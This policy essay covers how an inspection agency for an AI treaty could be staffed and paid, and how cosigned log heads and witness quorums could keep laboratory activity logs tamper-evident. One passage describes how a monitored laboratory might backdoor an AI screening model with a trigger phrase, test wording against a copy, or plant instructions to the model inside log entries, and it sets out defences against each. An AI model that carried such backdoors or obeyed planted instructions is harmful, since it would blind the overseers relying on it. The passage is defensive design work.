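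The CTBTO's spending provides a basis for a second estimate. The CTBTO had 340 staff in July 2025 and a budget of $139.3 million for that year (CTBTO, 2025), or about $410,000 per employee, including the cost of its worldwide network. A July 2026 CTBTO fact sheet lists nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million. An AI agency might have 15 people running servers, 5 investigators, 20 equipment examiners, 60 research inspectors (two for each log) and 50 managers and support staff. At the CTBTO's 2025 average, those 150 people would cost about $61 million. The two estimates are close, but both rest on guesses about how much inspection the treaty would require.

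A treaty covering 30 logs would need a much smaller operation than the IAEA's. The IAEA has about 2,560 employees, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, although many of them have no role in inspections. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations.

*Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that the IAEA receives an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy. Even so, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were empty in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed hiring. The CTBTO reports that its vacancy rate fell to 5 per cent in 2025. But a large pool of applicants may include few AI researchers. The IAEA's 2026 list of needs includes attracting qualified recruits from technology and other sectors it doesn't usually hire from.

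### $105,000 or $500,000

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They say senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The range for inspectors looks right. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy that closed in February 2026, offered an estimated $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. Even the head of the OPCW's verification division gets only about $191,000 a year, based on the monthly figure in OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. International officials usually pay no national income tax, so an inspector's $105,000 might be equivalent to a taxed salary of $150,000, but the gap is still very large.

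The pay range for engineers may overstate the problem, because it describes people who build the most advanced systems. An inspector has to understand that work but doesn't have to be able to lead it. Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind in *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, and it has recruited researchers for much less. In 2025 it offered up to £145,000, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*.

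More than half of that £145,000 was a "technical talent allowance" on top of the civil service salary. AISI's *Research Scientist* gives a base salary of £42,495 for researchers in the lowest band, and the allowance at least doubles their pay. Britain evidently did not expect to hire these people on its ordinary pay scale, and an international agency probably couldn't hire them on its ordinary scale either.

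American federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even typical AI specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The federal AI testing centre, CAISI, has also struggled to keep a director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, the centre's second change of leadership in that time. NIST (2026), which houses the centre, said by 30 September that its frontier assessment team was not hiring. These problems may be unrelated to pay, but good researchers also want an employer that will still exist, under the same management, next year.

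An AI agency could afford much higher salaries. Raising the pay of 60 research inspectors from $105,000 to $500,000 would add about $24 million a year, bringing the total to roughly $85 million, still well below the CTBTO's budget. It might be harder to persuade member states to pay an inspector more than twice what the OPCW pays its head of verification. The treaty could avoid an annual argument by setting a separate pay scale for research inspectors from the start.

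### Seven years and out

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and makes nearly all its professional staff leave after seven years. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), a report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a similar policy at the IAEA, known as the seven-year rule although no formal rule exists. New staff get a contract for two or three years, which the IAEA can extend to a total of seven.

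A limit stops people from staying in senior posts and blocking others' promotion. It also frees posts for countries that have few nationals on the staff. The IAEA had a legal motive too. In the 1990s several former employees took it to the tribunal that later heard Bustani's case, and the tribunal found that repeated renewals had given staff reason to expect another. The IAEA originally exempted inspectors, because they are expensive to train and their experience is valuable, but by 2019 it had been applying the limit to them for about a decade.

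The OPCW's term limit has caused it serious staffing problems. In 2023, 35 of its inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their terms, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). If the OPCW had about 100 inspectors then, as it does now, it lost about a third of them in one year. The loss came at a bad time because the pandemic had left junior inspectors with too little field experience.

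The OPCW's policy is probably the wrong rule, because its members have needed so many exceptions to it. In 2023 they conceded that it might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job (OPCW (2023)). The director may extend up to ten people's terms by up to three years. Former inspectors may return for up to three years and fill up to a fifth of inspector posts. The members call this an "exceptional and interim measure", but their decisions on it go back to 2014. In March 2025 they also let up to 20 former staff serve a second seven years, subject to a review in 2027 (OPCW (2025)).

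The same limit could do more harm in an AI agency. An inspector in their seventh year has to look for another job, and the obvious employers are the laboratories whose logs they read. The agency could keep paying research inspectors for two years after they leave and bar them from working for a monitored laboratory during that time. If a seventh of the 60 research inspectors left each year, each on a salary of $500,000, this would cost about $9 million a year.

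Different jobs also need terms of different lengths. Server staff and investigators get better as they learn the logs and the faults those logs have had, so they should be able to stay for decades. A research inspector's knowledge goes out of date, so a term of five to seven years might suit that job, with time away to do research at a university or a government institute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes a proposal by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA deputy head, to let new staff choose an open-ended contract after a year's probation. The IAEA could end the contract at any time with proper notice. Such contracts depend on managers who will dismiss people for poor work, but VCDNP reports that IAEA managers don't usually document good or bad performance. In an AI agency, a director under pressure could also use the notice clause to remove an inspector who had found something embarrassing,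 so inspectors would need a right of appeal.

### Borrowed researchers

Governments already supply some of the IAEA's staff. Sixteen countries, including China, Russia and the United States, have arrangements to fund junior professionals there, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025. As UNSCOM's history shows, lent staff can bring their government's influence with them. An AI agency would also face commercial conflicts of interest. A researcher from Google might be an excellent judge of OpenAI's log, but OpenAI would be very reluctant to let someone from a competitor see it.

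Contractors can also have conflicts of interest, because a good AI consultant usually has other clients. The IAEA, which had 280 consultants in June 2025, has tightened its contract terms on such conflicts. An AI agency could bar its contractors from working for any laboratory during the contract and for two years afterwards, but it would then have to pay them almost as much as permanent staff.

Training more people would help, though slowly. New IAEA inspectors complete a six-month training programme, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, and VCDNP suggests that member states could train candidates before they arrive. A course on recognising forbidden AI research would have to teach some of that research to students from dozens of countries. If the laboratories taught the course, inspectors would also learn the laboratories' idea of what counts as routine.

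Governments would also argue over security checks. The British institute's usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten (AISI). The CTBTO's staff come from 92 countries, and no government would accept another government's vetting of them all. The agency would therefore have to rely more on limiting what each inspector can see.

### Can AI read the logs?

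AI tools could reduce the number of experts the agency needs. The IAEA has started an initiative, SGAi, to find uses for AI in its inspection work, and it lists staff knowledge of AI among its 17 most urgent needs for outside support. Krawec describes a system the IAEA already has for collecting news and other public information about nuclear programmes. An AI model ranks each item by likely relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards it.

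The same division of labour would suit activity logs. Suppose inspectors sample 3,000 entries a month from each of 30 logs and need ten minutes per entry. They would need 15,000 hours a month, the work of about 107 people. If a model read the sample first and passed on one entry in 50 for an inspector to study carefully for an hour, 13 people could do the work. The other research inspectors could visit sites and interview staff.

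Reading everything would be expensive even with an AI model. At the rate assumed earlier, each log would grow by about 250 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, reading all 30 logs would cost about $270 million a year, roughly twice the CTBTO's budget. If the entries could not leave the site, the model would also have to run on the agency's own machines inside each laboratory.

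The more serious problem is where the model comes from. A monitored laboratory that supplied it could train it to pass any entry containing a certain harmless-looking phrase. A laboratory that knew which model the agency used could also practise on a copy until it found wording that the model let through, or its agents could hide instructions to the model in the entries. If another developer had made the open-weight model suggested earlier, the agency would not depend on the laboratory it was inspecting, but that laboratory could download a copy to practise on.

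Two models from rival countries would be safer than one if an inspector studied every entry that either model flagged. The agency could also test the models with invented violations. If a model caught all 300 in a random set, the agency could be about 95 per cent confident that the model missed fewer than one in a hundred violations of that kind. The test would not reveal a secret phrase that made a model pass violations, because the agency wouldn't know to include the phrase. So inspectors would also have to read a random sample of the entries that both models passed, and understand current AI research well enough to notice what the models missed.

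## Would a single custodian be a single point of failure?

Even a well-staffed agency can go offline, lose its records, have its signing key stolen, or sign heads it should refuse. If no other outsider holds the log heads, all four failures hurt the treaty, though an outage does far less harm than the others. Extra witnesses and copies prevent most of the damage, but they cause some delays and disputes.

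### When nobody else has the heads

If the agency's servers went down for three days, no laboratory could deposit a head, so each one could rewrite up to three days of entries before the service returned. Older entries would be safe. The outage could also hurt honest laboratories. If the treaty counted all chip-hours without an accepted head as undeclared, a site with 10,000 chips would accumulate 720,000 undeclared chip-hours. The treaty would have to suspend that rule during an outage, which would give a laboratory with something to hide a reason to attack the agency's servers. The sealed witness devices proposed earlier would solve both problems at sites equipped with them.

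Losing the archive is worse, because a witness with no record of a log accepts whatever head it receives next. Any laboratory could then rewrite its log from the first entry and get the new head signed. An honest laboratory could still prove its history with the old heads that the agency had cosigned, but a dishonest one could claim that it had lost its copies too. The treaty should therefore require laboratories to keep their cosigned heads, and treat a laboratory that can't produce them as harshly as one that can't produce its log entries.

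DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, lost a public log this way in September 2022. Its engineers were preparing to move a family of logs called Yeti to a larger group of database servers. According to *Yeti CT log database issue* (Rowley, 2022), somebody accidentally sent a delete command to every server in both the old group and the new one. The engineers noticed at once, but the command had already finished. They saved the almost empty 2024 and 2025 logs and recovered all but five certificates from the 2023 log, but the 2022 log was too big to recover.

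Outsiders had copies, but a user who checked found that Google's mirror of the 2022 log and the copy at a certificate search site both seemed to have fallen behind. Chrome retired both damaged logs from 14 October (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). An agency with ten servers would be just as exposed if one administrator could wipe them all. It needs at least one copy that its own staff can't delete, and somebody has to check regularly that the copy is up to date.

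A thief who has only the agency's key can't do much, because every head also needs the laboratory's signature. The key would be much more dangerous in the hands of the laboratory, which could alter an entry from March, recalculate the tree, backdate the new head to March, and sign it with both keys. The agency's archive would contain a different head for that day, but if nobody else had a copy, the parties would have to trust the agency about which one was real.

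DigiCert shut down another of its logs, CT2, in May 2020 after finding that attackers might have reached its signing key through flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers (DigiCert, 2020). It did not believe anyone had misused the key. As a precaution, it told certificate issuers to replace any receipt they got from the log after 5 p.m. on 2 May. DigiCert's three other logs ran on separate infrastructure and were unaffected.

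A cutoff like that is harder to apply to a treaty, because a thief can backdate a forged signature to before 2 May.

Dishonest signing is harder to notice than an outage and can go on for years without anyone knowing. The agency might sign dishonestly because a powerful member controls it, a laboratory has bribed an employee, or an intruder is using its key. If it colludes with a laboratory, it can cosign one history of the laboratory's log for inspectors and another for everyone else. When the agency is the sole keeper, its members have no heads of their own to compare, so mathematical checks can't reveal the deception to them.

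### Intruders in The Hague, Geneva and Vienna

An agency should expect break-in attempts. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their hire car held equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, and the Netherlands expelled all four. At the time, the OPCW was working on the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, for which Britain blamed Russia.

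Other intruders have broken into the systems of international organizations. In 2012 hackers took the contact details of more than a hundred experts from an old IAEA server and published them. In 2019 attackers compromised dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and most of the staff learned of it only when journalists reported it the following year. The International Criminal Court disclosed a serious attack in 2023 and another in 2025. Intruders also breached ICAO, which runs the passport directory described earlier, in 2016.

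Nobody has publicly reported that any of these intruders changed an inspection record. As far as is known, they wanted to read or copy information. An intruder would gain little by doing that to an archive of log heads, since the agency should be sending the heads to everyone. But an intruder might also want to replace an old head or sign a false one. Dedicated hardware would stop the intruder from copying the signing key, though not from using it while inside the network. Each party would receive and keep the daily root suggested earlier, which would expose any later change to the archive.

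### One flipped bit

A machine error can also ruin a log without anyone acting dishonestly. Fifteen months before the accidental deletion, DigiCert lost an earlier log, Yeti 2022, because a single bit flipped. Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors certificate logs, found the fault.

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's software computed the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and the result did not match the root in DigiCert's signed head. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021). Ayer then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

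DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have had to break SHA-256 to find an entry that matched the wrong hash, and it couldn't issue a corrected root because it had already signed a head with the wrong one. So it stopped adding entries. Another flipped bit ended a later DigiCert log, Nessie 2024, in 2023.

No website had a problem as a result, because browsers don't rely on a single log. At the time, Chrome and Apple required each certificate to carry receipts from two to five logs, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and only one of those logs had to still be in good standing. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users.

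More witnesses would not have caught Yeti's fault. A witness sees only hashes, and the wrong hash stayed in the same place in every later version of the tree, so all the consistency proofs would have passed. Ayer found the fault by downloading the entries. Under a treaty, inspectors might find such a fault years later, when they asked for the affected entry and it didn't match its hash in the log.

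Under the strict rule in Cankaya's draft, an honest laboratory would then fail the challenge. The treaty could safely make an exception for this case. Inspectors would hash the entry they received, flip each of the hash's 256 bits in turn, and accept the entry if any of the results was in the tree. A laboratory would need about 2²⁴⁸ attempts to find a false entry that passed, which is far beyond any computer. This is an inference from Ayer's test, which was not designed for a treaty.

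A bit could also flip in the agency's stored copy of a root. The laboratory's next consistency proof would then fail, and an honest laboratory would appear to have cheated. The agency could discover the error by checking the laboratory's signature on the stored head, which would no longer match. If there were other keepers, the agency could get a good copy from any of them, but a sole keeper could get one only from the laboratory under suspicion.

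### How many signatures are enough?

A treaty can avoid relying on one witness by requiring cosignatures from a quorum, such as any five of seven witnesses. A short calculation gives the right number.

Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of cosignatures that a head needs, and f the number of dishonest witnesses. To show two groups of governments conflicting versions of its log, a laboratory has to collect k cosignatures for each version, or 2k in total. A dishonest witness may sign both versions. An honest one signs at most one, because it refuses any head that doesn't continue from the last head it signed. The laboratory can therefore collect at most 2f + (n − f) = n + f cosignatures, so a split view is impossible if

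n + f < 2k.

Heads can still pass if up to n − k witnesses are absent or refuse to sign.

The table also assumes that each witness is up 99 per cent of the time and that outages are independent.

| Rule | Witnesses that may sign both versions | Witnesses that may be absent | Time without a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 88 hours a year |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 8.6 hours a year |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 18 minutes a year |
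| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 | 21 seconds a year |

Under the five-of-seven rule, the quorum fails only if at least three witnesses are down at once. There are 35 ways to choose three witnesses out of seven, so the chance that exactly three are down is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴. Adding the chances of four or more brings the total to 0.000034, so heads can get enough cosignatures about 99.997 per cent of the time.

A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign. Under the 4-of-5 rule, two dishonest witnesses can't create a split view, but they can block every head. Möller, the Sigsum developer quoted earlier, looks for rules that withstand both tactics. If as many witnesses may be dishonest as the rule allows to be absent, then f = n − k and the condition becomes 3k > 2n, so more than two-thirds of the witnesses must sign. 4-of-5 therefore withstands one dishonest witness, and 5-of-7 withstands two. A rule needs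 at least four witnesses to withstand one dishonest witness.

Möller warns against turning a 5-of-7 rule into 5-of-8 by adding an eighth witness. This cuts the downtime, but the laboratory could then get five cosignatures on each version by having two dishonest witnesses sign both and dividing the other six evenly.

The calculation also assumes that every government uses the same list of witnesses and the same rule. If one government accepted heads from seven witnesses and another used seven different ones, a laboratory could show each set a different version of its log, even if every witness were honest. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar point about certificates, where the people watching for fraud have to check all three cosigners if a browser accepts a signature from any one of them.

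### Seven witnesses with one landlord

The figure of 18 minutes a year is too low, because real outages aren't independent. Suppose three of the seven witnesses rent servers from the same cloud company, which is down 1 per cent of the time. Each of its outages takes down all three, leaving too few witnesses for a quorum. The quorum is then available 99.0 per cent of the time, no better than a single witness, and yearly downtime rises from 18 minutes to 88 hours.

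The same applies to dishonesty. If one government can give orders to three of the seven operators, then f = 3, and a split view becomes possible. The treaty would have to count witnesses by who controls them.

Engineers have already run into this problem. Sigsum's first built-in rule for real use rather than testing, "sigsum-generic-2025-1", has three witnesses, each run by a different company (Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis). In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) admits that all three companies have the same parent. Sigsum hopes to add more independent witnesses in later versions. It won't edit the existing rule, so that a proof that passes today will pass under the same name in ten years. Treaty drafters would want to keep old versions unchanged too, since it would otherwise be unclear which witnesses had counted on the date of a disputed head.

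Google's team has given 15 small witness computers, called ArmoredWitnesses, to trusted people. Their hardware and software designs are public, but transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts all 15 as a single "reputational unit" because the same team is responsible for them. Fifteen embassies with identical machines from one supplier would have the same weakness.

Shared software can also undermine a quorum. IPng Networks runs its witnesses on Omniwitness, which Google's team developed, and the ArmoredWitness builds on the same software. One bug in it could stop all these witnesses or make them all sign something wrong. The bug that led IPng Networks to retire one of its certificate logs, mentioned earlier, was in TesseraCT, another Google program, and put incorrect data into two of the log's entries. IPng also runs a log on Sunlight, which other people wrote. A treaty could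 similarly require independent witness programs, with none running on more than two of the seven witnesses. That would require at least four programs, which is a lot to ask, though a witness is a fairly simple program.

A witness can handle the load. IPng load-tested its staging witness, the last step before full service, at 600 requests a second, 1,200 times what the 30 logs assumed earlier would need. IPng has promised to support that witness until December 2029, but only on a best-effort basis, and its production witness has no launch date. transparency.dev also runs its staging witness on a best-effort basis. The parties to a treaty could use the software today, but they would need their own operators, preferably ones that don't all answer to the same two or three governments.

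### What if the world has only two camps?

Under a 5-of-7 rule, no bloc of states should control more than two witnesses, since three could block every head or help a laboratory show a split view. The seven witnesses must therefore come from at least four blocs that would not act together. Diplomats might struggle to find four such blocs, because many states lean towards Washington or Beijing.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) suggests dividing witnesses into regional groups, each with its own quorum. For example, the American side and the Chinese side could each choose three witnesses, and a head would need two signatures from each side. An American laboratory that wanted a split view would need at least one dishonest witness in each group. If all three Chinese witnesses were honest, each would sign only one version,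 so they would supply three signatures when the two versions needed four.

This arrangement relies on the parties' distrust of each other, so it doesn't need neutral states. But either side can block all heads by telling two of its witnesses to stop signing. If the agency acted alone, a side would have to gain control of it first to do that. The treaty should at least state that a head without a quorum still binds the laboratory that signed it. China could refuse to cosign an American head, but any government that had stored the head could still use it to show any later change to the laboratory's log.

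### Signatures from thousands of witnesses

Syta and colleagues designed a system, CoSi, to collect signatures from far more than seven witnesses. It arranges the witnesses in a tree, with the log operator at the top. Each witness exchanges messages only with its neighbours in the tree, so the operator doesn't have to contact thousands of computers directly.

CoSi also combines all the signatures into one. Each witness i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key G^xᵢ, where G is a public, number-like object (a point on an elliptic curve). For each head S, the witness picks a fresh random number vᵢ and sends G^vᵢ up the tree. The operator multiplies these values to get V and sends back the hash c = H(V ‖ S). Each witness replies with rᵢ = vᵢ − cxᵢ, and these replies are summed on the way up the tree to give r. Anyone can check the pair (c, r) against the product of the witnesses' public keys,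 and nobody can produce a valid pair without all their secret numbers. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the checker leaves their keys out of the product.

Syta and colleagues tested up to 33,825 witnesses on 32 computers, adding a 200-millisecond delay to every exchange to simulate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting the signatures one by one was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time.

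The witnesses were simulated in one laboratory, with up to 1,058 on the same machine, so the test didn't measure whether thousands of real operators would keep their servers running. It does show that the number of witnesses needn't limit a treaty. All 188 signatories of the test ban treaty could sign as witnesses, a number close to the limit for collecting signatures one by one.

A treaty couldn't use CoSi's most attractive feature, the combined signature of about 100 bytes, because it relies, like Ed25519, on elliptic curves, whose security is now in doubt. With ML-DSA, each witness would have to add a separate signature of about 3.2 KB. A head with five cosignatures and the laboratory's own would take up about 20 KB, so 30 logs each producing one head a minute would need about 315 GB a year instead of 110 GB, which is easily affordable. Signatures from 188 governments would increase a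 head to about 600 KB and the yearly total to about 9.5 TB. If all the governments signed only one head an hour from each log, the total would fall to about 160 GB.

CoSi has to restrict who can be a witness, because otherwise an attacker could register thousands of fake ones. This is easier under a treaty than on the internet, because the number of governments is limited and their identities are known.

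### If the agency's signature is compulsory

Negotiators may want a quorum that must always include the agency, but that would leave the agency as a single point of failure. For example, a head might need cosignatures from the agency and any four of six other witnesses. If the agency is available 99 per cent of the time, the system can't be available more than that, however many other witnesses it has. And if the agency refuses to sign a laboratory's heads, nobody else can get them accepted.

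The rule's one advantage is that a split view is impossible as long as the agency is honest, even if all the other witnesses are corrupt. Chrome's engineers have considered a similar rule for website certificates. Their slides, published by transparency.dev, list policies ranging from cosignatures by two outside mirrors to a compulsory cosignature from Chrome itself. But Chrome's users have already chosen to trust Chrome, while the parties to a treaty would want protection from their own agency as well as from the laboratories.

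Extra votes are a better way to give the agency special weight. Suppose it has two votes, six other witnesses have one each, and a head needs six of the eight. The other six can pass a head without the agency if they all sign. By the same calculation as before, with votes in place of witnesses, a split view is impossible even if the agency and one other witness are dishonest. On the earlier assumptions, heads could get enough votes about 99.94 per cent of the time.

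The treaty could also have an emergency procedure that lets the parties vote to accept heads with fewer cosignatures for 30 days while they replace a witness that has stopped working. Publishing each of these heads on a website would make a split view risky during that time. Syta and colleagues describe a similar exception for a phone maker, which requires many cosignatures for automatic updates but few or none when the owner unlocks the phone and installs the update by hand. Witnesses then gain little by withholding cosignatures to extort the company.

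### Four ways to arrange it

A treaty could make the agency the only keeper, make it one of several witnesses, use it as an archive while every party keeps a copy, or set up two agencies.

| Design | Delay | Who can see how busy a laboratory is | Likely disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole keeper | One server's reply | The agency | Whether anyone should believe the agency |
| One of seven witnesses, five needed | The fifth reply, usually within a second or two | Seven operators | What to do if witnesses have signed different versions |
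| Archive with a copy at every party | None, but parties find problems only when they compare copies | Every party | Which copies are complete |
| Two agencies, both needed | The slower agency's reply | Two agencies | Which agency to believe if they disagree |

Using a single custodian is the cheapest and most private arrangement. It also leads to the fewest formal disputes, because only one copy of the log heads exists. But a government that suspects the agency has no other copy to compare with the agency's.

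With seven witnesses, the waiting time is trivial when heads come once a minute. But an honest laboratory's mistake can block the log permanently. Suppose its server crashes, restarts from an old backup, and signs two conflicting heads before anyone notices. If four witnesses have accepted one version and three the other, neither version can ever collect the required five cosignatures, because honest witnesses never switch versions.

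Benjamin and colleagues expect such accidents with certificates, and let the issuer start a new log while everybody investigates the old one. A treaty could let a laboratory do the same if it recorded both conflicting heads as the first entries of the new log. The treaty would need to limit how many new logs a laboratory could start because, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, somebody could otherwise add entries to a log numbered far ahead of the current one, where nobody would think to look.

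If every party receives a copy, the laboratories lose some privacy unless they pad their logs. The copies will also differ, because some ministry's server will fail and leave a gap in its archive, but the parties don't need a majority vote on what happened. One head with valid signatures is evidence whoever holds it, and a gap in another country's archive doesn't contradict it. The parties would have to count how many unrelated governments stored the head at the time only if someone had stolen a key or broken a signature scheme.

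The copies must be available when needed, and Google's lagging mirror of the Yeti log shows how easily they fall behind. The agency could ask each party to sign and return the daily root. A missing reply would suggest that the party had stopped storing heads. But a government could sign the root without storing anything, so the agency should also ask each party for a few randomly chosen old heads.

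The certificate world is moving towards wider copying. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires each issuer in a trial of new certificates to provide a mirror that all the others can use. Geomys closed its Tuscolo2025h2 log in January 2026, after Google had measured no downtime, and released the archive as a torrent, which anyone who downloads it can help to share (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). A treaty agency could release each year's heads the same way, and universities and journalists would then hold copies that no government had supplied.

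Adding a second agency would introduce a new weakness whether a head needed one signature or both. If one is enough (n = 2 and k = 1 in the quorum calculation), a laboratory can show each agency a different version, so a split view is possible even when both agencies are honest. They would find out only when they compared heads. If both signatures are required, one dishonest agency can't create a split view with the laboratory, but an outage at either agency stops signing. Both would be running 98 per cent of the time, leaving 174 hours of downtime a year, twice as much as with one agency.

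Two agencies could work better as archives than as a quorum, particularly if they exchanged heads every minute and had different administrators, buildings and software. The extra cost would be modest, around $3 million a year on the staffing assumptions made earlier. The political drawback might be greater. If one agency sat in a country friendly to the United States and the other in one friendly to China, each side would probably cite the friendlier agency in a dispute.

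The strongest arrangement would probably make the agency one of about seven witnesses and also give every party a copy of all the heads. If negotiators could get only one of these, the copies look more valuable. Syta and colleagues designed their quorum of witnesses for people who must decide immediately whether to trust what they receive, over an internet connection that an attacker may control. A government can wait an hour and compare its heads with those of 20 others. The quorum would mostly help inspectors inside a laboratory who have no secure connection to the outside, since they could check five witness signatures on a laptop before asking for the first log entry.
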